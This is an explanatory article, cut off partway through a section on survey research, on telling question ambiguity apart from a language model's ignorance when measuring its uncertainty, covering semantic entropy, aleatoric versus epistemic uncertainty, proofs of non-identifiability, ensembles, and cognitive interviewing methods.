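# Separating question ambiguity from ignorance when measuring a language model's uncertainty

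## Two reasons a model can look unsure

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Researchers evaluate these models by asking them questions and comparing their replies with an answer key, the list of answers that count as correct. Many evaluations also record how sure the model appears to be, because people who know which answers are doubtful can check those and trust the rest.

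A model can look unsure because it does not know the relevant fact, or because the question has more than one reading (definite interpretation) and the wording does not settle which one the asker meant. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, illustrate the second case with the question "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 animated film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film.

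Suppose an evaluator asks this question a hundred times of a model that knows both casts. (Here, a model knows something if it reliably gives the right answer once the question has only one reading.) If the model takes the question to be about the older film half the time, it answers Holloway fifty times and Johansson fifty times. A model that knows neither cast could produce the same tally if its training text linked both names to The Jungle Book and it guessed between them. The evaluator can't tell the two models apart from these tallies, but can do so by adding "2016" to the question. The well-informed model then answers Johansson every time, while the guessing model still splits its answers evenly.

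A model that knows only the 2016 film would answer Johansson every time, and would look certain about a question with two right answers. Tang and colleagues therefore separate the number of right answers a question admits, which they call world ambiguity, from the number that a particular model can reach, which they call model ambiguity. They compared the two on AmbigQA, a collection of ambiguous questions that people had typed into Google. More capable models could reach more of the right answers, though even the strongest fell well short of the full list. Learning more can also make a model look less sure, which complicates treating confidence as a sign of knowledge. If the model that knows only the 2016 film learned about the 1967 cast, for example, its answers may begin to split.

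An ambiguous question has two or more plausible readings with different correct answers. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) uses much the same definition. If Holloway had voiced both snakes, the missing date would not make the Jungle Book question ambiguous, because the answer would be the same either way. That question is also underspecified, which means that its ambiguity comes from a missing detail. Some questions are ambiguous even though no detail is missing. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) quotes one from AmbigQA: "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?" The answer key accepts both "dyslexia" and "anagram", and the ambiguity is in the meaning of "mix up". Ignorance, by contrast, is not knowing the answer to a question whose reading is fixed.

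### What evaluators measure

A confidence measure is any number an evaluator takes as the model's confidence. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compares sixteen such measures across five models and sorts them into families by where the number comes from.

Answer probability is the product of the probabilities a language model assigns to the tokens in an answer, where tokens are the small pieces of text the model writes one at a time. Its weakness is that it applies only to one exact wording. "Johansson" and "It was Scarlett Johansson" split the probability between them, although they mean the same thing.

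An evaluator can measure agreement among repeated answers without access to the model's internals. The evaluator asks the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model picks its words, and counts how many answers agree. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, drew ten answers per question and took the share that matched the answer the model gives with the randomness switched off. Semantic entropy, a more elaborate measure of the same kind, groups answers that mean the same and measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. In its simplest form it is −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group. It is zero when every answer falls in one group and log 2, or about 0.69, when the answers split evenly between two groups, as they would for both of the fifty-fifty models above.

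Stated confidence is what the model reports on request. In a common version the evaluator feeds the question and the model's own answer back to it and asks for the probability, between 0 and 1, that the answer is correct. (Some measures combine answer probability with agreement.)

Whatever the measure, evaluators mostly use it to check calibration or to decide when a model should abstain, or decline to answer. Calibration is the match between confidence and the share of answers that are correct. Of the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 70% confidence, about 70% are right. For abstention, Cole and colleagues use a simple rule in which the system gives its highest-scoring answer if the score exceeds a chosen threshold and otherwise gives none.

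Honesty tests rely more heavily on the same numbers. They try to show whether a model says what it believes, but nobody can observe belief directly, so confidence-based tests use a confidence measure as a stand-in. If a model confidently gives one answer when asked plainly and a contrary answer when the prompt gives it a reason to be untruthful, the tester infers that it believed the first answer and records the second as a lie. That inference holds only if both replies answer the same question. A person who says "Holloway" on Monday, thinking of the cartoon, and "Johansson" on Tuesday, thinking of the later film, has not lied. Ambiguity distorts calibration measurements in a similar way. If the answer key lists only Johansson, a confident and well-founded "Holloway" counts as an overconfident mistake.

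### Readings first, then answers

Cole and colleagues offer a formula that pulls the two sources of doubt apart. Answering a question, on their account, involves working out what it means and then finding the answer to the question so understood. In probabilities:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(answer | reading) × P(reading | question), summed over all readings.

Ambiguity shows up in the factor P(reading | question), the model's distribution over possible interpretations. Ignorance shows up in P(answer | reading), the distribution over answers once the interpretation is fixed. Cole and colleagues illustrate the difference with an old-fashioned question-answering program that translates the question into a database query and then runs it. The program may be unable to determine which query the asker intended, or it may run the right query on an incomplete database.

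The model that knows both casts gives each reading a weight of 0.5, so its probability of answering "Holloway" is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The guessing model answers "Holloway" with probability 0.5 on either reading, so its total is 0.5 whatever weights it gives them. It could be certain that the question concerns the 1967 film and still produce the same tally.

A model can also be unsure for both reasons at once, and this is probably common. If a model gives the two films equal weight, is certain of the 1967 cast, and is evenly split between the two names for 2016, it gives "Holloway" a probability of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A model that considers only the 1967 film and is 75% sure who was in it gives the same probability. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) describes a method that shows a model ten differing answers to a question and asks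 why they differ. For one AmbigQA question, the differences were attributed to both loose phrasing and a missing fact.

In the formula, P(reading | question) describes how a model weighs the readings, which need not reflect how ambiguous the question is. The one-film model puts all its weight on 2016, so it has no uncertainty about meaning even though the question is ambiguous. The formula also assumes that a model which has settled on a reading answers just as it would if the question had spelled that reading out. Nor can the two factors be read directly from a present-day model. Cole and colleagues acknowledge that the most competitive systems never construct an explicit interpretation, which makes the two kinds of uncertainty hard to separate. An evaluator has to estimate them from behaviour, and the choice of measure matters. In their experiments, agreement among repeated answers was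 a better guide than answer probability when questions were ambiguous.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Much of the research on this problem uses an older pair of terms from statistics and engineering. Aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin for dice) comes from chance, while epistemic uncertainty (from the Greek for knowledge) comes from not knowing enough. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, cite Hora (1996) and Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) for the distinction. Engineers assessing the safety of technical systems were using related ideas by 1990.

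Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty with a coin toss and a Swahili word. Before a toss, nobody can do better than even odds on heads or tails. Someone who speaks no Swahili may also put even odds on whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but a dictionary would remove that doubt, and nothing comparable exists for the coin. This is why epistemic uncertainty, like the doubt about the word, is usually described as reducible, and aleatoric uncertainty, like the doubt about the coin, as irreducible.

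The difference between ambiguity and ignorance matters for a language model that can abstain or ask a question back. An argument popular among Bayesian statisticians holds that the difference may not matter, because someone who has to bet right now should bet the same way on an even chance whatever its source. But people and programs often don't have to bet right now. They can decline, wait or look for more information, and then it matters a great deal whether there is any to find.

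So which of the two is an ambiguous question? Researchers disagree, and the disagreement runs through the papers an evaluator is likely to consult.

Several papers treat ambiguity as a form of aleatoric uncertainty, or equate the two. Staliūnaitė and colleagues list ambiguity, noise and conflicting inputs as sources of irreducible uncertainty. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, describe ambiguities in language as "so-called aleatoric uncertainty", and *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), on medical questions, attributes aleatoric uncertainty to vague input from users. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) equates the two when it measures uncertainty. It generates several clarified versions of a question, labels the average spread of answers within each version epistemic, and labels the rest of the total spread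 aleatoric.

Others keep ambiguity separate. Cole and colleagues call doubt about meaning "denotational" uncertainty, contrast it with epistemic uncertainty, and set aleatoric uncertainty aside in a footnote. Prabhudesai, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Understanding and Identifying Uncertainty in AI-Generated Responses*, give unclear prompts their own category, alongside the variability of the world and gaps in the model's knowledge. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, classify the ambiguity of human language as aleatoric uncertainty, but then call the two-way split "too crude" and introduce a separate category for uncertainty in the input.

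Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position* that the standard definitions of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty contradict each other even in toy cases. Suppose a learning program has to predict a yes-or-no outcome, and its data have left only two theories: the outcome is certainly yes, or it is certainly no. Some researchers define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement among the surviving theories, which makes it as high as possible here. Others define it by how many theories survive, which makes it close to zero, because the program has ruled out everything in between. Definitions of aleatoric uncertainty also conflict. A straight line fitted to data that follow a curve will leave some error, however much data the program receives. Researchers who define aleatoric uncertainty as whatever error the chosen type of model cannot remove include that error, while those who define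 it as noise in the data exclude it, since a more flexible model would remove it.

Kirchhof and colleagues also argue that, in a conversation, the same doubt can be aleatoric and epistemic at the same moment. If a user asks "Who voiced the snake?", the chatbot has only the text so far, which can't settle which film the user means, so the doubt is aleatoric. But the chatbot could ask "Which film?", and the user's reply would settle it, so the doubt is also reducible and therefore epistemic. Kirchhof and colleagues follow Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen in concluding that the labels mostly reflect which uncertainties an analyst intends to reduce.

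This seems right about chatbots, but less damaging to the terms than it first appears. Hüllermeier and Waegeman had already warned that neither notion is absolute. In their example, two groups of data points overlap when described by one feature but separate when the researcher adds another, so uncertainty that looked irreducible goes away. Adding "2016" to a question has much the same effect. The labels make sense once the available information is fixed, and a test set usually fixes it, because the model gets one question, gives one reply, and cannot ask for clarification. Kirchhof and colleagues acknowledge that the terms remain useful, provided that authors define them.

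Aleatoric uncertainty here means uncertainty that comes from the question or the world, so the model could not remove it by knowing more. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model lacks, and more or better knowledge could remove it. Ambiguity counts as aleatoric under these definitions. Knowing what most askers mean can make one of the two films more likely, but a model can't learn from film history which one this asker had in mind. Calling ambiguity "irreducible" would be wrong, though, because the asker can remove it with a single word and an evaluator can remove it by rewriting the question. The plain words "ambiguity" and "ignorance" are safer where they are sufficient.

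### Several right answers without any ambiguity

"Name one princess in Frozen" can also split a model's answers evenly between Anna and Elsa. The request has one obvious reading, and a model that knows the film well may still say Anna half the time. In the formula, this split appears in P(answer | reading), which was supposed to measure ignorance but does so only when each reading has a single right answer.

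*Why Don't You Know?* separates such cases by design, using 539 matched sets of questions. Each set has a version with one right answer, a version that accepts any of several, and a version with a key detail removed. "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War" accepts either side. A model that knows all N equally good answers may give each a probability of only 1/N, and a measure based on one answer's probability will then wrongly indicate a gap in knowledge. The question-writing instructions show how to remove a detail by taking a question about Dogri, a language of the Jammu region, and replacing the region's name with "that region". Nobody can then answer properly without asking which region. The paper also objects to calling either kind of doubt aleatoric in the strict sense, because a clarification removes the ambiguity and the variety of good answers is not noise.

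Models may also behave differently in the two cases. *MAQA* (2024), a test set of questions that explicitly ask for several answers, includes a small qualitative comparison with ambiguous questions. One ambiguous question was which religion has the highest population in Africa, where the answer depends on the source and the year. Models tended to choose one interpretation of this question and repeat it, even though the prompt had told them to expect more than one answer. When a question explicitly asked for a list, they gave distinct answers.

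Imagining the follow-up question helps distinguish an ambiguous question from one with several right answers. If the model would need to ask "Which film do you mean?", the user has information that the model lacks. Asking "Which princess do you mean?" would gain nothing when any princess will do, so the model should just name one. Counting the right answers doesn't capture this difference. Tang and colleagues propose that a model should abstain if it can reach no valid answer, reply if it can reach one, and ask for clarification if it can reach two or more. This rule is reasonable for their AmbigQA questions, where extra answers generally come from extra readings. But if asked to "Name one princess in Frozen", a model following the rule would ask the user which princess to name.

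## Why one confidence score cannot tell ambiguity from ignorance

A model that knows both princesses in Frozen and splits its answers evenly between them has a semantic entropy of 0.693, the same as a model guessing between a right name and a wrong one. In a November 2025 paper, revised in January 2026, Tomov and colleagues prove that no other number calculated from the answer distribution alone can tell these cases apart. They also built two test sets to measure how much this matters in practice.

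Their paper calls any question with several right answers ambiguous, even if it has only one reading, like the Frozen question. The proofs hold regardless of why a question has several answers. The experiments mostly use questions with a single reading, so they are weaker evidence about underspecified ones.

### What total uncertainty consists of

The argument compares two probability distributions over answers, after grouping answers that mean the same. The model's distribution, p, gives the share of the time it would produce each answer. The true answer distribution, q, gives each answer's probability of being the correct one. For "Which hormone do I lack if I have type 1 diabetes?", q puts all its weight on insulin. For "Which medication should I take for type 2 diabetes?", it divides the weight among metformin, sulfonylureas, DPP-4 inhibitors and others. (What those weights ought to represent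 is a hard question, and probably the weakest point of the approach.)

Tomov and colleagues define total uncertainty as the cross-entropy between q and p, which is the sum of two terms:

CE(q, p) = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

Cross-entropy, −Σ q log p, is the average surprise of someone who expects answers in the proportions p when they arrive in the proportions q. The surprise at an answer is minus the logarithm of the probability expected for it, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. The entropy of the true distribution, H(q) = −Σ q log q, is the surprise that even a perfect model could not avoid. It represents aleatoric uncertainty and is zero when only one answer is right. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q‖p) = Σ q log(q/p), is the extra surprise that comes from p differing from q. It represents epistemic uncertainty and is zero only when the model's distribution matches the true one.

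Semantic entropy is H(p), which is none of these three quantities. An evaluator who uses it as a sign of ignorance assumes that H(p) rises and falls with KL(q‖p).

When the model splits its answers 0.5/0.5, H(p) is 0.693 nats. If the truth is also 0.5/0.5, the aleatoric term is 0.693 and the epistemic term is 0. If only one of the two answers is right, the aleatoric term is 0 and the epistemic term is −log 0.5, or 0.693. The evaluator's score and the total uncertainty are the same in both cases, so even an exact measurement of the total would not show whether the model was ignorant.

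### When one answer is right

Semantic entropy has done well in published tests, and Tomov and colleagues can explain why. Almost all of those tests use questions with one right answer. For such questions, q assigns all its probability to that answer, so the epistemic term reduces to −log p(right answer), which is large when the model gives the right answer little probability.

When a question has only one right answer, high entropy implies ignorance. Suppose there are two candidate answers, one of them right, and the entropy is at least 0.5. Neither answer can have a probability above about 0.8, because a more lopsided split would have lower entropy. The right answer therefore has a probability of at most about 0.8, and the epistemic uncertainty is at least −log 0.8, or about 0.22. It may be much higher, since the right answer could be the less probable one. The same reasoning works for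 any number of candidates, but the maximum probability is different.

Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee. If the entropy is below 0.325, some answer has a probability of at least 0.9. If that answer is right, the epistemic uncertainty is at most 0.11. If it is wrong, the right answer has at most 0.1 and the epistemic uncertainty is at least 2.3. The entropy doesn't show which of these is the case, so the most that anyone can prove is a statement about averages:

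Pr(right | low entropy) ≥ 1 − L / (−log(1 − γ) × Pr(low entropy))

Here γ is the smallest probability that the top answer can have at that entropy (0.9 in the example), and L is the model's loss, −log p(right answer), averaged over all the questions. A confident wrong answer has a loss of at least 2.3 nats, so a model with a low average loss can't give many of them. If L is 0.5 and the model gives low-entropy answers to 80% of the questions, at least 73% of those answers are right. If L is 1 and the model gives low-entropy answers to the same 80%, at least 46% of them are right.

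This holds for a set of questions as a whole, but not necessarily for any one of them. A model may learn a common mistake and repeat it every time, and *Why Don't You Know?* lists such consistent errors among the main failures of agreement-based measures.

### When several answers are right

Both links depend on q putting all its weight on one answer. When q is spread over several right answers, high entropy may just mean that the model has learned that spread. Low entropy is no longer reassuring either, because a well-trained model should spread its answers as q does, and one that always gives the same answer may be missing the others.

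Tomov and colleagues turn this into a result about non-identifiability, meaning that the data cannot determine the quantity of interest. In words, every answer distribution a model could produce is compatible with no epistemic uncertainty and also with a great deal of it. In symbols, for any distribution p over K ≥ 2 answers there are true distributions q₁ and q₂ such that

KL(q₁‖p) = 0 and KL(q₂‖p) ≥ log K.

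To prove this, let q₁ equal p, so the model is exactly right and the divergence is zero. Let q₂ put all its weight on the answer with the lowest probability under p. With K answers, that probability is at most 1/K, so the divergence is at least log K. Since p is the same in both cases, any function of p returns the same number. This includes semantic entropy, the probability of the top answer, and the gap between the top two answers.

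The result rules out a guarantee only for an evaluator who knows nothing about q, and evaluators often know something. If an evaluator knows that a question has three equally good answers, the epistemic uncertainty follows exactly from p. An appendix to the paper works through this case and shows that the usual interpretation is reversed. Low entropy now proves ignorance, because a model that keeps repeating one answer has missed the other two. The problem therefore arises when evaluators pool questions without checking how many right answers each one has.

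The result also covers only functions of p. A measure that uses the wording of the question, the model's internal activations or its answers to a clarified question has more information. In *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*, Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026) get around the proof by training two separate outputs, one to predict the model's errors and the other to predict how much human annotators disagree. They acknowledge that separate outputs can still be uninformative, but their design shows that p lacks outside evidence about how many answers are acceptable.

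Good calibration cannot replace that evidence. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a forecaster who reports the overall rate for every case is calibrated. If 12% of companies default on their debts, a model that answers "12%" for every company is perfectly calibrated, but its answers do not distinguish sound companies from failing ones.

### Asking several models

An ensemble, a group of models that answer the same question, may help separate ambiguity from ignorance. If every member divides its answers between Anna and Elsa, the spread presumably comes from the question. If each member always gives the same name but the names differ between members, at least one member must be ignorant. The usual measure of disagreement between members is mutual information, the entropy of the pooled answers minus the average entropy of each member's own answers.

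Mutual information can't exceed the pooled entropy. When only one answer is right, high mutual information therefore implies high pooled entropy, which implies ignorance as before. When several answers are right, high pooled entropy no longer implies ignorance. For example, one item in the new test sets asks for one component of the fire triangle, and heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct. Suppose one model always says "heat", another "fuel" and a third "oxygen". Their mutual information is log 3, or 1.10 nats, the highest possible value for three answers. If the true distribution gives each answer a probability of one third, the pooled distribution matches it and its epistemic uncertainty is zero. If only "oxygen" were right, the epistemic uncertainty would be 1.10 nats, but the mutual information would be the same.

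Even in this example, disagreement proves that at least one member has the wrong distribution, however many answers are right, because two different answer distributions can't both match the truth. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) shows that the average member's epistemic uncertainty exactly equals the disagreement within the ensemble plus the epistemic uncertainty of the pooled prediction. This result uses a different way of pooling, which averages the logarithms of the probabilities, and a matching measure of disagreement. The members' average ignorance is therefore at least as large as their disagreement. Tomov and colleagues' proof is compatible with this result because it concerns the pooled prediction.

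A lower bound is of limited use when the remainder could be large. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call the remainder "invisible" because it includes every mistake that all members of the ensemble share. If three models have all learned the same myth, their agreement makes the ensemble look well informed.

Their experiments are more favourable to ensembles than their theory. Among the larger public models they tested, disagreement between ensemble members ranked the model's avoidable error better than entropy or a linear probe did. The task was predicting the next token in ordinary text, where many continuations are usually possible, and they estimated avoidable error by the distance from a bigger reference model such as Qwen2.5-72B. Answering questions is a different task, but the result is a reason to keep considering ensembles. Saving compute by sharing training between members may not be worthwhile,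 though. When members shared the first half of their training, the fitted trend implied that they lost about 63% of the disagreement found among independently trained models.

### Testing the measures against known distributions

The proof shows that this failure is possible, but measuring how often it happens requires questions for which q is known. Tomov and colleagues made two sets of such questions by extending MAQA and AmbigQA. They first used GPT-4.1 mini to reword each question to ask for a single answer. For example, "What are the essential components of the fire triangle?" became "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?"

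They then estimated q from English Wikipedia, which they divided into about 65 million short passages. For each right answer, they searched for passages containing both the answer and a keyword from the question. A passage can mention Steve Jobs and Apple without saying that Jobs founded the company, so they used another model, Gemma 3 12B, to check that each passage stated the fact. They used each answer's share of the confirmed passages as its probability. Heat, fuel and oxygen had 32 or fewer passages each and probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. Elsa had 188 passages and Anna had 91, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. After dropping questions in which at least one right answer had no passages, they had 468 questions in the set they call MAQA* and 2,553 in AmbigQA*.

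They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B, each in a base version, trained only to continue text, and an instruct version, trained further to follow instructions. For each question, they drew 30 answers and calculated KL(q‖p) as the true epistemic uncertainty. They scored each confidence measure by the probability that, of two questions, the one it marks as more uncertain has the higher true epistemic uncertainty. Random ranking scores 0.5. For comparison, they used TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions with one accepted answer each.

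| Measure | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Small neural network on the same activations | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Mutual information, three-model ensemble | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

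The ensemble's scores fell furthest, from the most consistent on TriviaQA to chance level on MAQA*. Iterative prompting, which puts a possible answer in the prompt and checks whether the model changes its own answer, was designed for questions with several right answers but did no better than semantic entropy. Most measures scored higher on AmbigQA* than on MAQA*, largely because many AmbigQA* questions have one dominant answer and so are close to single-answer questions. On the questions with the most evenly spread answers, several measures ranked questions in reverse order, as expected from the case with three equal answers.

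The researchers trained linear probes to predict epistemic uncertainty from the model's activations just before it began to answer. On MAQA*, the linear probe beat semantic entropy for all six models, by 0.04 to 0.07. It had the advantage of training on examples labelled with the true epistemic uncertainty, which semantic entropy does not use. The margin and the test set are both small, but the researchers' conclusion that the activations hold nothing useful beyond p seems too strong.

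The TriviaQA baseline also contains ambiguous questions. Using labels from a language model, Staliūnaitė and colleagues estimate that about 16% of its questions are ambiguous, but their accuracy figures for ambiguous, unambiguous and all TriviaQA questions are consistent only if the share is closer to half. Ambiguous questions probably lower the TriviaQA scores, in which case the true gap between single-answer and multi-answer questions is larger than the table shows.

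### Is frequency in text a fair standard?

All the numbers for the two new sets depend on treating Wikipedia counts as the truth. The justification is that a perfectly trained language model would presumably reproduce the frequencies in its training data. Earlier studies had found that models do better on facts that occur often, and Tomov and colleagues found the same in their sets. They also repeated the counts with two other large text collections, RedPajama and the Pile, and got similar distributions. But they concede that nobody has shown that language models approach these frequencies as training data grow.

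A more basic objection is that "Anna" is not half as good an answer as "Elsa" just because Wikipedia mentions Elsa about twice as often. A model that always answers "Elsa" is never wrong, but Tomov and colleagues' procedure gives it an epistemic uncertainty of about 0.87 nats, because it substitutes a probability of 0.01 for the right answer that the model never gives. That is more than the 0.693 nats it would assign to a model that tosses a coin between a right and a wrong answer to a single-answer question. For most purposes, an evaluator would want the opposite ranking.

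It is also unclear whether a model should reproduce counts of mentions. How often Wikipedia states a fact differs from how often people give it when asked to "name one", and a model could match either frequency. Checking the counts against other collections doesn't resolve this, because those counts are also of mentions. The problem is most acute for instruct models, which gave one answer nearly every time on most questions. Tomov and colleagues describe this as a collapse and count it as a failure to represent the distribution. But developers train these models to give good answers, and giving the same correct answer every time meets that goal.

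Only part of the argument holds under a looser standard, where any right answer will do and ignorance is −log of the total probability a model gives to right answers. The 0.5/0.5 model then has an ignorance of 0 if both of its answers are right and 0.693 if only one is. These are the same values as in the equal-entropy example, so high entropy still cannot show ignorance. Low entropy regains its old meaning, though, because a model that usually gives right answers and keeps giving the same one is probably right, and it no longer matters that it leaves out the others.

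So the looser standard repairs one of the two links, and measures should fail less badly under it. Staliūnaitė and colleagues' results fit that. They used the original AmbigQA questions, accepted any listed answer, and tested how well a predictor given only semantic entropy could pick out a model's errors, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. For Qwen3-14B it scored 0.64 on TriviaQA and 0.42 on AmbigQA. That is a clear loss, but a long way from random. (Iterative prompting scored 0.01 on AmbigQA, so its failure doesn't depend on the frequency standard.)

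Another remedy is to build a world in which the probabilities are known. Dai and colleagues simulated three, including one in which papers go through peer review. A program generates each case and its outcome, and the model reads a memo that leaves out some of the relevant facts. The exact probability of each outcome follows from the program, so the right standard isn't open to dispute. One memo, for instance, describes a theoretical paper with a 0.860 chance of acceptance. The drawback is that the model has to learn the rules of an invented world from example cases, which is quite different from recalling a fact such as who was in a film.

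### Does the result cover underspecified questions?

Tomov and colleagues restrict their claims to questions that more precise wording would not settle, and leave underspecified questions to methods based on clarification. The proof does not need this restriction because it does not depend on why q is spread out. It applies to "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?" as much as to the Frozen question. In later work from the same group, Tang and colleagues do treat the Jungle Book question this way. They start from a true answer distribution over Holloway and Johansson, although they use only the list of answers with nonzero probability and not the probabilities themselves.

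The frequency standard works less well for underspecified questions. For the Jungle Book question, q would have to reflect how many askers mean each film, and Wikipedia passages don't record that. However, the proof covers only one distribution p, from one wording. The evaluator can add "2016" to the question and get another distribution, which can separate the well-informed model from the guessing one.

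AmbigQA* probably contains some underspecified questions anyway. One example in the paper is the question of where the New Orleans Saints played at home after Hurricane Katrina, and the answer seems to depend on which game the asker means. The experiment therefore can't show how the measures behave on each kind of question.

*Why Don't You Know?* uses matched question sets to separate the kinds of uncertainty, and it tested the same three instruct models. Confidence measures tracked answer quality best on single-answer questions and less well elsewhere. When a question lacked a key detail, the models nearly always picked a reading and answered it with apparent confidence. Low entropy was misleading there because the correct response was to ask for the missing detail. Stated confidence did better than most measures on these questions. It was the best kind of measure for Qwen 2.5 14B and the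 second best for Gemma 3 12B. The proof doesn't rule this out, because stated confidence comes from a separate prompt in which the model can consider the question again, so it isn't a function of p.

### Newer and larger models

No study appears to have repeated the ranking experiment on a 2026 frontier model. *ProbabilityBench* includes recent models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Sonnet 5.5, but it measures how accurate their reported probabilities are, not whether entropy reveals ignorance. *Entropy Is Not Enough*, listed on the NeurIPS 2025 conference site, looks like an earlier version of the paper by Tomov and colleagues because it makes the same claims in nearly the same words, so it shouldn't count as a second confirmation. Staliūnaitė and colleagues come closest to replicating the experiment, but they used a different standard of correctness and models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

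The proof holds for a model of any size. Size might change how often the problem arises, but the evidence is discouraging. Tomov and colleagues tested four versions of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy became a better guide as the models grew, with its score rising from 0.78 to 0.93. On MAQA* the score fell from 0.69 to 0.52, and on AmbigQA* it barely changed. Their explanation is that a small model often hasn't learned any of the right answers, so its guesses vary widely and high entropy goes with ignorance. A larger model has learned more of the answers, and the remaining variation increasingly reflects the ambiguity of the question.

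## How survey researchers find questions that people misunderstand

Survey researchers faced this problem long before language models existed. A government survey puts the same question to thousands of people and adds up their answers. If some of them take a word differently from the people who wrote the question, the total will be wrong, with no sign of the error. *Survey Questionnaire Construction* (Martin, 2006) calls "avoid ambiguity" a truism of questionnaire design, but cites research in which people understood ordinary words such as "you", "children" and "work" in very different ways.

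### Four stages of answering

Much of the research uses a four-stage account of answering that the psychologist Roger Tourangeau proposed in 1984. A respondent (the person answering) has to understand the question, recall relevant information, form a judgement from it, and fit that judgement to the kind of answer the survey accepts. These stages are called comprehension, retrieval, judgement and response. In Cole and colleagues' formula, P(reading | question) corresponds to comprehension, and P(answer | reading) covers the other three stages.

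A comprehension mistake is hard to spot because the respondent can complete the later stages correctly while answering the wrong question. Martin quotes a US health question that asks how many times in the past 12 months the respondent has "seen or talked with a doctor or assistant". Telephone calls count. Suppose a man visited his doctor three times and phoned twice. If he thinks the question is only about visits, he remembers all three, counts them correctly and answers "three". He would give the same answer if he understood the question but forgot the calls, thought they were more than a year ago, or counted five contacts and ticked the wrong box.

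A researcher who checked these answers against the doctor's records would find two contacts missing from each, and might well blame memory. A calendar might help the men who forgot or misdated the calls, but not the man who misread the question.

Martin cautions that little research shows people going through the stages in order, and people in a hurry may skip some. It is safer to use the stages as a checklist of places where an answer can go wrong than as a description of how people think.

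### Asking people how they understood the question

The standard way to check comprehension before a survey starts is cognitive interviewing, in which a few people answer the draft questions and explain how they arrived at their answers. Cibelli Hibben and de Jong describe the procedure in *Cognitive Interviewing*. Researchers first write down what each question is meant to measure, so that they can compare people's interpretations with it. They then interview perhaps five to fifteen people for about an hour each and record the sessions. Afterward they rewrite the questions that caused trouble and, ideally, test the new versions in a second round.

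In the think-aloud method, respondents say what they are thinking as they work out an answer, and the interviewer mostly just encourages them to keep talking. Someone counting the bedrooms in a house may wonder aloud whether to include the den. The method is good at finding problems that nobody anticipated, but many people find it unnatural and tiring. It probably also misses ambiguous words that people interpret instantly, without noticing another possible meaning.

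Follow-up questions, known as probes, can target a particular stage. "What does the term 'outpatient' mean to you?" tests comprehension, "How did you remember that?" is about retrieval, and "How difficult was it for you to pick a response?" is about the last stage, choosing a response. Cibelli Hibben and de Jong list "How sure are you of your answer?" as a probe of judgement. Evaluators ask a language model a similar question when they ask it to state its confidence, but a person who has misunderstood a question can still be quite sure of their answer.

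The interviewer can also ask respondents to put the question in their own words, which shows which parts they have dropped or replaced. If the man with the three visits says "You want to know how often I went to the doctor", the interviewer has found the problem. However, people can often restate a rule without knowing how it applies to an awkward case, so researchers also use vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented people. In one, Maria is a housekeeper who lives with her employers during the week and with her husband and children at weekends. When asked where a census form should list her, only 36% of respondents said with her employers, as the instructions required.

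An interviewer who probes hard for a particular problem may make it seem present when it isn't. Probing only when somebody seems confused will miss the people who have confidently misunderstood. The samples are also too small to show how common a misreading is, and volunteers in a laboratory tend to think harder than people who answer a survey at home.

To find out whether unclear terms affect a survey's results, researchers have to change the question and compare the answers. Fowler (1992) did this with seven questions based on national health surveys. Pretests had shown that the questions contained poorly defined terms. After Fowler revised them to define those terms, the estimates changed significantly. If misreadings had caused only random errors, the errors would have tended to cancel out in an average, so the change suggests that they leaned one way. It doesn't prove that the new answers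 were right, because nobody knew the true figures.

### The floor lamp experiment

Schober, Conrad and Fricker (2004), in *Misunderstanding Standardized Language in Research Interviews*, avoided this difficulty by asking people about made-up facts. They gave 109 people in a laboratory fictional floor plans, job descriptions and receipts. Professional interviewers from the US Census Bureau, who never saw these documents, then telephoned them and asked twelve questions from real government surveys. The respondents answered from the documents. Each question came with an official definition of its main terms, so each had a right answer.

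Half of each respondent's documents described easy cases and the other half hard ones. One question asked whether someone had bought household furniture. The easy case was a receipt for an end table, and the hard case was a receipt for a floor lamp. The official definition excludes lamps, so the right answer was "no". In another hard case, a woman babysat for several families in the same week, which officially counted as one job.

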